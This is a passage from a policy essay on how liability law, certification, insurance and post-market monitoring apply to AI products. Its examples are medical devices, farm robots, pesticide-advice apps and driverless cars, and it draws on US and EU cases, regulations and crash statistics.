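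Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026. The centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). That reply is weak on compensation, because fines under the Act go to the authorities and not to victims. The new product liability rules fill much of the gap for physical injuries caused by defective software, but they don't cover a patient whose hospital carelessly used software that wasn't defective. That patient still has to prove negligence under national law.

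### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, how a medical device reached the market can determine whether a patient may sue its maker. In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its strictest form of review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked his claims. That law bars states from imposing safety requirements on devices that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Court treated liability under state law as such a requirement.

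The Court had reached nearly the opposite result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), about a pacemaker wire that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) review. The agency had found the wire equivalent to an older product and had not required a particular design, so a verdict against the maker wouldn't conflict with any federal decision. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

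Since nearly all authorised AI devices in the US went through the 510(k) route, most of their makers can still face such claims. But an FDA rule specific to a type of device can block claims that would impose different requirements, as a federal appeals court decided in a 1997 case about tampon warnings. The special controls that the FDA writes for a new type of AI device could have a similar effect if they are detailed enough.

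Even when a device has premarket approval, its maker can be sued for breaking FDA rules if state law imposes a matching duty. Courts disagree about whether a failure to report injuries to the FDA can support such a claim. In 2013 a federal appeals court allowed an Arizona patient to sue Medtronic for not telling the FDA about problems with a pain pump. Five years later, Arizona's Supreme Court held that state law imposed no duty to report to the FDA. Where courts allow these claims, a maker that hides incidents from the FDA risks damages as well as a fine.

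*Riegel* has a reasonable argument behind it, which is that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, while the FDA is supposed to weigh both. This argument is weaker for faults that appear after approval, because the maker usually learns of them first. It would be weaker still if the FDA accepted less evidence before sale for generative AI and granted those products premarket approval. Patients would then lose their right to sue even though the review had not resolved the main doubts.

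### Money losses and software in American courts

American courts generally don't let a buyer sue in tort, the law of negligence and product liability, when a defective product causes only financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered supertankers sued over faulty turbines that had damaged only the turbines themselves. The Supreme Court held that such losses belong in contract law, where businesses can bargain over who bears the risk. A hospital that loses income because its software delays scans would therefore need a contract that covers the loss. The rule makes sense for a large hospital group with lawyers but is harsher on a small clinic that had to accept the maker's standard terms.

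Courts also differ on whether software is a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) summarises an article in which the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc found that the same online gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another. She argues that the usual tests for defects fit AI badly because they were written for things with fixed properties, not things that behave. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

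Bills in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defective design. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about the model. More recently, several senators from both parties have called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

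The RISE Act would give developers a good reason to disclose known weaknesses. But it would leave doctors liable for errors that the software helped cause, and the experiments on radiologists described earlier suggest that doctors miss many of these errors.

### Certification as a minimum standard or a shield

Supporters of both liability and certification often claim that each strengthens the other, and European law mostly supports this claim. A product that breaches a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, and a certificate of compliance is not a defence by itself. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, lawyers at Freshfields, write in *EU Trends and Developments* (2026) that a breach of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would directly inform a court's view of whether a product was defective. Makers therefore have a reason to meet the certification standard and to keep looking for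 faults the assessor missed.

American courts take a similar approach where federal law doesn't block the claim. Meeting a safety regulation counts in the maker's favour but doesn't settle the case, and neither does following common practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though few tugs carried reliable radios at the time. By the same reasoning, a court could find a hospital negligent for not checking its software's accuracy even if most hospitals don't check either.

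Premarket approval is the main case in which certification shields the maker from liability. Hardly any AI companies have sought it, presumably because the extra trials cost more than the lawsuits they expect. If more companies sought it for the legal protection, they would produce better safety evidence.

Assessors can be liable too. Women with PIP breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had failed to discover the manufacturer's fraud. Germany's highest civil court rejected one such claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. The threat of a large verdict gives a notified body a reason to be stricter than its paying customers would like.

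### Few injuries lead to claims

Liability can encourage safety only if injured people file claims. In a 1991 study of New York hospitals, Russell Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Errors in diagnostic software are harder to notice than most medical mistakes, so the share of injured patients who file claims over them could be even lower.

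Suppose a drop in a product's sensitivity harms 100 patients, two of them claim compensation, and those two receive $500,000 each. The maker pays $1 million. If it finds the drop itself and tells all 100 patients, 30 might claim, and it would pay $15 million. It would save some money by preventing later injuries, but perhaps less than the extra $14 million. A maker that only wanted to limit its legal costs might therefore decide not to look for the drop.

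### How insurers treat AI

An insurer that pays the claims has a financial reason to ask for monitoring. In the 1980s, for example, the insurer for Harvard's teaching hospitals noticed that anaesthetists accounted for an outsized share of its malpractice payments. The hospitals responded in 1985 with minimum standards for monitoring patients' breathing and circulation during anaesthesia, and the profession adopted similar standards nationally the next year. Serious accidents and premiums later fell, though better equipment and training also contributed.

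Some insurers are trying something similar with AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out if a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time fell to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims. The insurer has to measure performance at the start, and somebody has to measure it again before a payout, so premiums help pay for evidence about drift. But such a policy wouldn't cover the man's injury if the software normally missed one blockage in ten.

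Other insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI more broadly. Insurers base prices on past claims, and they have few involving AI. They also worry that a single faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. In Europe, Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies cover the directive's new liabilities, including lost data and psychological injury.

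An insurance exclusion can encourage caution if the maker has enough money to fear a large verdict. A small company with few assets can go bankrupt and leave the patient without compensation. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do much less to prevent harm than scholars assume, partly because good safety advice is expensive and competitors can copy it. Anaesthesia may have been an unusually favourable setting for insurers to prevent harm, since one insurer covered a group of closely connected hospitals and accidents were easy to notice.

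### Records that can be used in court

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from writing things down. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which its compensation fund linked to 124 deaths. In a 2008 presentation, the company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports and write "does not perform to design" instead. An investigation the company commissioned found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed its lawyers didn't want them to.

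More openness doesn't always lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, but the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that disclosing errors leads to ruinous liability. However, hospitals often have a continuing relationship with their patients, which the maker of stroke software lacks.

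Liability can also make suppliers withdraw. In the 1990s patients sued DuPont over failed jaw implants that contained a small amount of its material. The company won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that their withdrawal led to a large fall in new implant patents. A foundation model developer that earns little from medical customers might also decide they aren't worth the risk, leaving device makers with fewer models to choose from.

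Lawmakers have tried to protect useful records and repairs. US federal courts don't accept a later repair as proof that the original product was defective. Hospitals can send reports to approved patient safety organisations, such as the one ECRI runs, and generally keep them out of lawsuits, but this protection doesn't extend to device makers. Under the EU directive, a recall or an update doesn't by itself prove a defect.

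The directive requires a maker to disclose only the evidence it has, so one that never measured sensitivity on a particular scanner has no results to disclose. The court will presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act's logging rules for medical devices don't apply until August 2028. Until then, the patient would have to rely on device law or on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult. Osborne Clarke's *Robotics at a global regulatory crossroads* (2025) points out that test results and monitoring data can help a maker rebut a presumption of defect. This gives an honest company with a good product a reason to keep such records, but gives none to a company that suspects its product is bad.

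The best remedy is to make failing to monitor a system cost its maker more than monitoring it. Courts could presume a defect whenever a maker fails to do the monitoring required by its approved plan, and the maker could rebut this only with evidence from real use. The presumption would apply even if the maker had no records to disclose. Lawmakers could also exempt makers from punitive damages, which some US courts add to punish bad conduct, for faults that they find through their own monitoring and report promptly. Injured patients would still receive full compensation for their losses.

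## Applying the procedures to agriculture

Farm AI products carry very different risks. A driverless weeding robot can run somebody over. An app that recommends pesticide doses can ruin a crop or poison the person spraying, and software that diagnoses sick animals can miss an infectious disease. Of the three, the robot faces the most rules in the European Union, although its accidents are the easiest to notice.

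### Autonomous field machines

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will govern most field robots that manufacturers sell in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive with no transition period, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by CEMA, which represents European makers of farm machinery. An autonomous machine must stay within a defined working area, using a physical border or obstacle detection. It must also send alerts to any human supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. If software makes decisions in a safety function, the machine must store data on each decision. After an accident, this data would help an investigator find out whether a robot had detected the person it hit.

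Manufacturers normally assess their own machines, but a European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that need third-party assessment. These include safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and guards for the rotating shafts that carry power from a tractor to its equipment.

It is unclear how much AI the "self-evolving" category covers. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomous machines with machine learning and AI-based safety systems as needing official certification. Mondo Macchina's *Agricultural machinery, the novelties of EU Regulation* limits the category to systems that continue to learn after sale, which fits the wording better. On that reading, a robot that recognises people with a fixed model could go on sale without the outside check that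 a new shaft guard needs. Learning after sale adds a danger, because the robot may come to behave differently from the one the manufacturer tested. But a fixed model can also fail to recognise a child lying in tall maize, and a manufacturer that never thought of testing for this won't find the fault by assessing its own robot.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023) lets the European Commission add seriously risky types of machine to the list. One ground for doing so is that methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain. The Commission must also consider near misses and at least four years of accident data. New kinds of robot won't have such a record, so the Commission would have to rely mainly on the uncertainty to add them.

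The regulation's rule on changes has a similar gap. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it requires new protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. Retraining that made a robot slower to recognise people might meet neither condition.

These machines were also due to come under the AI Act until 2026, when the amending regulation (EUR-Lex) removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements to avoid overlap. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in the meantime, and that the effect of the transfer depends on what the Commission writes.

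The new requirements may not cover fixed models either. The Commission has to write them only for AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and a safety component is high-risk under that article only if the product needs third-party assessment. If "self-evolving" has the narrow meaning, a robot with a fixed model may not need that assessment. The Commission could bring such robots under the requirements by adding autonomous machines to the list of categories that need third-party assessment.

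### Tractors and the equipment on them

Tractors have a separate law, *Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which also covers trailers and interchangeable towed equipment. Piovaccari and colleagues point out that it does not address autonomous vehicles. The AI Act requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing new tractor rules, but sets no deadline like the one for machinery.

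The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors but not machinery mounted on them, so an autonomous tractor and the sprayer mounted on it come under different laws. The sprayer's boom might reach 12 metres to each side, while the tractor's cameras cover only the path of its wheels. Each product could pass its own assessment even though the boom could hit someone standing beside the tractor's path. Somebody has to assess the two together, and the company that sells the combination is best placed to do it.

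### Testing whether a robot stops for people

ISO 18497:2024 is the main international standard for partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machinery. It sets out design principles, methods for verifying safety functions, and the information that manufacturers should give users about the remaining risks. It also specifies a test obstacle that represents a seated person.

Piovaccari and colleagues describe how testers in Japan and France have turned these principles into trials. In Japan, testers place obstacles in front of and behind a tractor, which must give a warning if the obstacle is in an outer zone and stop if it is in an inner one. The French protocols are more demanding. Testers check a robot's sensors in a chamber filled with fog or rain, and test whether the robot stays inside an irregular, whale-shaped field. They also place a heated dummy of a child in its way,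 standing or lying down, in a field or between orchard rows.

No internationally recognised certification process exists yet, so a robot that passes in one country may have to pass different tests in another. The trials are also too small to show that failures are rare. If a robot stops for the dummy in all 60 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on its failure rate, which is far too high for a machine that may meet people every day. The manufacturer therefore needs an independent safeguard, such as a bumper that cuts the power on contact, and has to keep the robot slow enough for the bumper to prevent serious injury.

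### Pesticide advice

Most farm advice software can go on sale in the EU without any assessment, because it fits neither of the AI Act's routes to high-risk status. One route covers regulated products such as machinery, and a farm advice app is not one. The other is a list of sensitive uses, which does not include farming. The list's entry on critical infrastructure covers road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital networks, but not food.

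If the same model controlled a sprayer directly, it would be part of a machine, and the Machinery Regulation would apply. The law therefore treats a wrong dose differently depending on whether a computer or a farmer sets the sprayer. The pesticide itself does need official approval, and European and American law both require users to follow its label, which sets the maximum dose for each crop. This leaves the farmer responsible for catching the app's mistakes, even though many farmers use such an app because they find labels hard to interpret.

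Two recent projects have tried to build checks into AI advice for farmers. In one, in Ghana, a language model drafts a reply to a farmer's pest report, and software compares the draft with a database of registered pesticides. An extension officer, a public employee who advises farmers, then approves or edits it. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 reports from training workshops. The officers made substantive changes to 19 of them (14%), and 16 of those changes concerned the choice or dose of pesticide. Some changes only added a local brand name or an exact dilution, so 14% overstates the rate of dangerous advice. However, the officers may have missed some errors, which the 14% does not include.

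The project also tested the software on 1,240 simulated questions, and a second language model judged the answers. Answers from a small language model working alone complied with pesticide rules 62% of the time, compared with 94% for the full system. At that rate, about 74 of the full system's 1,240 answers would break a rule.

*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Bangladesh that constrains a language model with ordinary rules. If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming the crop, the system asks which crop it is. If the text mentions potatoes but the photograph shows rice, it withholds advice on chemicals until the farmer chooses one of the two crops. It refers questions about some especially dangerous chemicals, such as paraquat, to a national call centre, and it deletes any dose that the official guidance does not support. When the researchers inserted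 118 wrong doses into correct answers, the system caught 114 and rejected none of the 38 original answers.

Those results are good, but the check covers only doses, so an answer could pass while recommending a permitted dose of a pesticide that does nothing against the pest. The tests show that the rules mostly work as designed. They did not measure farmers' decisions or what happened to their crops, so they don't show whether farmers are better off.

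### Animal-health diagnostics

The FDA does not require animal devices to be approved before sale, so a company can sell software that looks for tumours in dogs' X-rays or lameness in videos of cows without showing the agency any test results. The FDA can act against a device that is unsafe or misleadingly labelled, but vets and owners are not required to report problems. The US Department of Agriculture licenses test kits for infectious animal diseases, but its rules don't apply to software that reads images. EU device law covers only products for use on people.

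The lack of review appears to have affected quality. In 2025 the American and European colleges of veterinary imaging specialists said that no commercial AI product for reading animals' scans met the standards they wanted for transparency, validation and safety. These specialists compete with the software for work, but buyers have little published evidence to contradict them.

Monitoring should be easier for livestock than for crops. Cattle in the EU have individual ear tags, dairy farms measure milk every day, and a laboratory can usually confirm an udder infection within a few days. A maker of software that detects these infections could match each alert to a test result and pay to test a random sample of the cows that the software had cleared. These products go unmonitored mainly because lawmakers have chosen not to require monitoring.

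A reasonable rule would let makers sell most animal diagnostics without prior approval but require them to publish their test results. But software that farmers rely on to rule out highly contagious diseases should need independent assessment before sale, because a mistake on one farm can harm many others. In Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the virus had spread widely before anyone identified it, and the authorities slaughtered more than six million animals.

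### What farm records leave out

A hospital can compare a scan with the patient's diagnosis because both are in the same file, but crop records seldom allow such a comparison. Vedamurthy, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture*, reviewed India's public farm data and found no dataset that met all five of their criteria: timely delivery, enough detail to study single plots, common formats, clear rules on access, and checks in the field.

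India's Soil Health Card scheme tests soil and recommends fertiliser. Laboratory staff combine samples from a grid square that covers several farms, so the result has no permanent link to one plot. Farmers receive the result as a static document, often too late to inform their decisions. The national crop insurance scheme divides the country into different units, and the two sets of boundaries share no code. Researchers therefore can't easily check whether farms that followed the soil advice had better harvests.

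Even with a common code, the researcher would need to know what each farmer did. In a national survey of 3,600 farmers, 82% knew about the soil cards but only 48% reported following the recommended fertiliser rates. If farmers follow a pesticide app's advice at a similar rate, about half its users may not do what it recommends. Harvests on those farms, good or poor, are not evidence of whether the app's advice works.

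Insurance records on yields often reach the central system several weeks after harvest, too late to warn other farmers that season. Farmers in different regions also use different names for the fall armyworm, a destructive caterpillar, so a computer may count reports of one outbreak as reports of several pests.

India is trying to fix some of these problems. By 2024–25 the government had mapped 253 million plots and issued 60 million farmer IDs, and the state of Telangana runs a data exchange that outside developers can use with consent. Vedamurthy and colleagues conclude that data, rather than algorithms, are the main obstacle to farm AI in India. Their review did not test any algorithms, so it supports the claim that data are an obstacle, but not that they are a bigger one than algorithms. For monitoring, though, data probably are the main obstacle, because without good data the maker of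 even a perfect model could not prove that it worked.

### Why 2,000 fields can count as 185

Neighbouring fields tend to have the same soil, pests and rainfall, so their results are partly repeats of one another. If a study has N fields in equal groups of m, and the correlation between results in the same group is r, the number of independent fields that would carry the same information is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

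Suppose a company tests its app on 2,000 fields, 50 in each of 40 districts, and the correlation between results in the same district is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the variation comes from differences between districts. Dividing 2,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 gives about 185, so the study provides as much information as about 185 independent fields. If treatment fails on 10% of fields, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points, instead of the 1.3 that 2,000 independent fields would give.

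| Districts | Fields in each | Total fields | Equivalent independent fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 185 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 192 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 345 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 714 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling the number of fields in the same districts adds almost no information. The last row is the most useful for a regulator because it shows that 200 fields in 200 different districts provide slightly more information than 2,000 fields in 40 districts.

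A one-season trial samples only one year's weather, however many fields it includes. Suppose a recommended dose scorches leaves only in an unusually hot spring, which happens one year in five. A one-season trial would have an 80% chance of missing the problem, and a three-season trial would still have a 51% chance. The company would need 14 seasons to have a 95% chance of including at least one hot spring. It could save time by running the trial in regions with different climates or by spraying plants in heated greenhouses.

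The delay also makes a hospital's control chart poorly suited to crops, because each field adds only one harvest per season. By the time the chart showed a problem, farmers might have followed the bad advice for another year.

### One wrong dose

Suppose a European tomato grower asks an app how to treat leaf blight. The label allows 2.5 grams of fungicide per litre of water, but the app recommends 25. The leaves scorch within days, and the harvest brings in €8,000. It would have brought in €20,000 without the blight and €17,000 with the correct treatment, so the overdose cost the grower €9,000.

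To prove that the app's advice damaged the crop, the grower needs the app's record of the conversation, evidence of what went into the sprayer, and leaf samples taken soon after the damage appeared. An unsprayed strip would help show how much damage the blight did. If the grower waits until harvest to complain, the residue may have broken down, and the company can blame the heat, the disease or a counterfeit pesticide.

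| Loss | Possible source of money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The grower's crop | Contract claim against the app company | The terms may limit damages to the price of the subscription |
| The grower's crop | Negligence claim against the app company | He must prove carelessness, and he exceeded the label's limit himself |
| The grower's crop | Crop insurance | Policies usually cover weather and other natural causes, not a wrong dose |
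| The grower's health | EU product liability claim against the app company | He must link his illness to the overdose |
| A neighbour's vegetables, grown for her own table | EU product liability claim against the app company, or negligence claim against the grower | She must prove that the spray drifted onto them |

The grower's crop is the largest loss and the hardest to recover, because the EU's product liability law excludes crops grown for sale. The neighbour might still get compensation for a few rows of beans. If an extension officer approved the dose, the grower could also try to sue the officer's employer, though many countries limit claims against public bodies.

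Insurance that pays according to average yields in an area, as India's national scheme mostly does, pays nothing to a farmer who is the only one in the village to follow the bad advice, because one farm's loss hardly changes the average. If every farm follows the advice, the scheme may pay, but the public and the insurers pay for the app company's mistake.

American farmers have better prospects in court. In 2000, peanut growers in Texas used a new Dow herbicide whose label recommended it wherever peanuts were grown. They said it stunted their plants in alkaline soil. The federal regulator had approved the product without assessing how well it worked. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court held that federal pesticide law did not block the farmers' claims over defective design and inadequate testing. But those claims concerned a chemical, and a company that only gives advice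 could argue that it never sold a product.

Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing, because an expert witness could cost much of the €9,000 at stake, and most of the world's farmers have far less at stake. Crop advice therefore meets neither condition under which monitoring tends to find errors, since the errors are hard to observe and the company that makes them rarely pays for them.

### Fixed limits on the dose

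The medical rules depend on outcome data that farms don't produce, so a regulator can't simply copy them for an app that advises farmers on pesticides. But the regulator can prevent the worst errors without any outcome data. A pesticide's official label already states the highest dose for each crop, how often a farmer may spray, and how long to wait before harvest. The app should have to check every recommendation against these limits with ordinary code, and give no dose if it can't find a matching entry.

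A dose limit, unlike a limit on the number of users, makes a bad recommendation less harmful to the person who follows it. An assessor can also test the limit by trying doses just above and below it for every entry in the table.

The table has to be accurate, but the people who compile it now often have to work from documents written for human readers. Vedamurthy and colleagues report that official Indian growing guides typically run to 40–60 pages and mix units and trade names. Regulators should publish the limits in a machine-readable form, with a date on each entry because apps may reuse old answers. In the Ghanaian simulation, the software answered about 60% of questions with saved advice that an expert had approved. If the government bans a pesticide, the company has to delete every saved answer that recommends it.

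Label limits aren't enough. The farmers in the Texas peanut case say they lost crops while using the product as its label recommended. The limits also don't help if the app misidentifies the pest.

### Trials over several seasons

A company whose app advises farmers should have to test whether farmers who use it do better than farmers who rely on their usual sources of advice, such as extension officers and pesticide sellers. Researchers should randomly assign whole villages to use the app or not, because neighbours share advice and pests move between their fields. They should choose many districts with a few villages in each, and measure pesticide use and farmers' health as well as yield.

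European authorities normally test new varieties of the main field crops for at least two growing seasons before listing them for sale. For an app that gives pesticide advice, three seasons would be a reasonable minimum, with release widening after each one. In the first season, an officer would approve every recommendation. In the second, the app could answer routine questions on its own in the districts where it had done well. After the third, it could go on general sale.

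The language model will probably change before the trial ends. The company could keep each season's questions and photographs from farmers, along with records of what happened to the crops, and test every new version on them. A version that gives different advice on many of those cases should go back to the stage where an officer approves each answer.

### Sentinel farms and extension workers

After release, most users won't record enough to judge the advice. A regulator could pay a small number of sentinel farms to keep complete records of every dose, the weather, pest damage and the yield of each plot. The farms would also leave a narrow strip unsprayed for comparison, and the regulator would pay for the lost crop. As the table above shows, 200 sentinel farms spread over 200 districts could be more informative than thousands of ordinary users in a few places.

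The regulator should choose these farms at random and pay enough for poor farmers to take part, because farms that volunteer, like hospitals that volunteer for monitoring, may be the best-run ones. Rare errors, such as a fault that affects one field in 1,000, would probably not appear on any of the 200 sentinel farms.

Extension officers could find some of those rarer errors because they see many farms. Every correction an officer makes to a draft is already a report of a possible fault, and the Ghanaian software records these corrections. Officers should also be able to report scorched crops from the field, using standard names for the crop and pest, and send leaf samples within days. Two similar reports about the same advice could be enough to suspend it until an expert reviews it.

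Officers can't check everything for long. If one officer serves 1,000 farmers, each farmer asks three questions a season, and each check takes ten minutes, the checks would take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Li and colleagues describe officers as already extremely scarce. After the first season, officers would do better to visit a random sample of farms, including some that have not complained. Officers should also be able to report in confidence, since the ministry that employs them may be promoting the app.

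### A compensation fund

Since few farmers can sue, app companies could pay into a fund that compensates farmers harmed by an app's advice, without requiring proof that the company was careless. The farmer would have to show that the app gave the advice and that he followed it, and an officer would confirm that the advice could have caused the damage. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines through a similar fund since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

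A fund to compensate farmers for losses caused by an AI system's recommendations could cost little. Suppose farmers receive a million recommendations in a season, one in 2,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $300. The fund would pay $150,000 for 500 losses, or 15 cents per recommendation, plus the cost of running it. But one bad update could harm thousands of farms in the same week, so the fund would need reserves or reinsurance.

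A flat charge would give a careful company no advantage over a careless one. Companies whose advice leads to more claims should therefore pay more, and a company that recommended a dose above the label's limit should repay the fund in full. Farmers could bear a small part of each loss, so they still have a reason to read the label. The fund would also improve monitoring, because farmers who expect to be paid have a reason to report damage while someone can still investigate it.

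### Manufacturers' objections

CEMA (2024) argued that the AI Act could impose costly and redundant third-party certification on farm machinery. It asked for self-certification based on a thorough risk assessment, saying that farm AI mostly operates in low-risk rural settings. *Ethical, legal and regulatory considerations relating to the use of AI* (2024), a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, similarly argues that the risks are limited where few people are present. The report's main editor worked for the tractor maker John Deere.

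The complaint about duplication was fair, and the 2026 amendment largely dealt with it by putting the requirements for machinery in one law. The argument about rural settings is weaker. In 2023, American workers in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting died on the job at a rate of 20.3 per 100,000, compared with 3.5 for all workers. Farms are also homes, and children play on them. A robot in an empty field is less likely to meet anyone, but there may also be nobody near enough to stop it or call an ambulance. The ITU report itself mentions that a laser weeder could set a field on fire.

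Self-certification is reasonable for a slow, light robot that can't seriously injure anyone even if its software fails. For a heavy machine that depends on AI to avoid people, an outside body should at least run the tests with the dummy. The manufacturer needs to run such tests anyway, so the extra cost would be modest compared with the cost of developing the machine.

Cost is a more serious objection for advice apps. A small company that serves poor farmers could not pay for a three-season trial, and farmers who lost access to its app might turn to a general chatbot that doesn't check its advice. The requirements should therefore depend on how many users an app has and what it recommends. Every app that gives pesticide doses, including a general chatbot, should have to apply the label limits. This would cost little once governments publish the limits in a usable form. Only apps with many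 users should need the full trial, and governments or aid agencies could pay for part of it, as they already do for much of the advice farmers get from people.

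## Applying the procedures to driving and to decisions about people

Driverless cars produce the outcome data that farms lack. Their cameras film collisions, their computers log what the software did beforehand, and the company can count every mile. But when software helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, there is usually no record of what happens to the people turned down, so nobody learns whether the software was right about them.

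### California's staged permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies introduce driverless vehicles in steps. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

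Fifty thousand driverless miles provide very little evidence of safety. Human drivers in the cities discussed below have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A system that crashed five times as often would have a better than one-in-three chance of finishing 50,000 driverless miles without a crash. To show with 95% confidence that its system crashes less often than human drivers, a company would need about 740,000 miles without a crash.

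The decision therefore depends mainly on the safety case, a kind of assurance case. Covington (2026) explains that it must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV evaluates its substance, with outside technical help if necessary. Before allowing a commercial service, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define that term. Leaving it undefined lets officials respond to dangers they hadn't foreseen, but it also means that the final approval has no set threshold.

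After release, the DMV can restrict a company without banning it, by limiting its fleet size, area or speed, or by keeping its cars off the road in bad weather. A company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, and may have to drive more test miles and revise its safety case to get one. It must also report its mileage, system failures and hard braking. Hard braking is much more common than crashing, so it could give an earlier warning of a problem.

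### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, looks for defects in driving software after it is sold and can order recalls, but does not approve the software before sale. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. The current rules, set out in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and apply if the automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

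| Crash involving a driverless car | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle is towed | 5 calendar days after the company hears of it |
| Damage is likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month |
| Damage is smaller, but the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or hit something | 15th of the following month |

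A company must report even if it has heard only an allegation, and it doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame. That avoids the main weakness of medical device reporting, where the maker judges whether its own product may have contributed to the harm. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from its data alone. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA refused requests to add mileage and independent verification. The agency regards the order as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. It plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in 2028, into a permanent regulation.

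Another weakness is that the company writes the description of the crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify these descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields on the same forms. The damage locations showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Of 512 crashes whose forms named a police agency, the model classified 237 as too minor for a police report because the description never mentioned the police. The companies may not have intended to mislead anyone, but to a regulator that reads only the descriptions, the crashes will seem less serious than the full forms indicate.

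### Driverless and human crash rates

The latest comparison comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
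| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo counted its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA and calculated human crash rates from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police.

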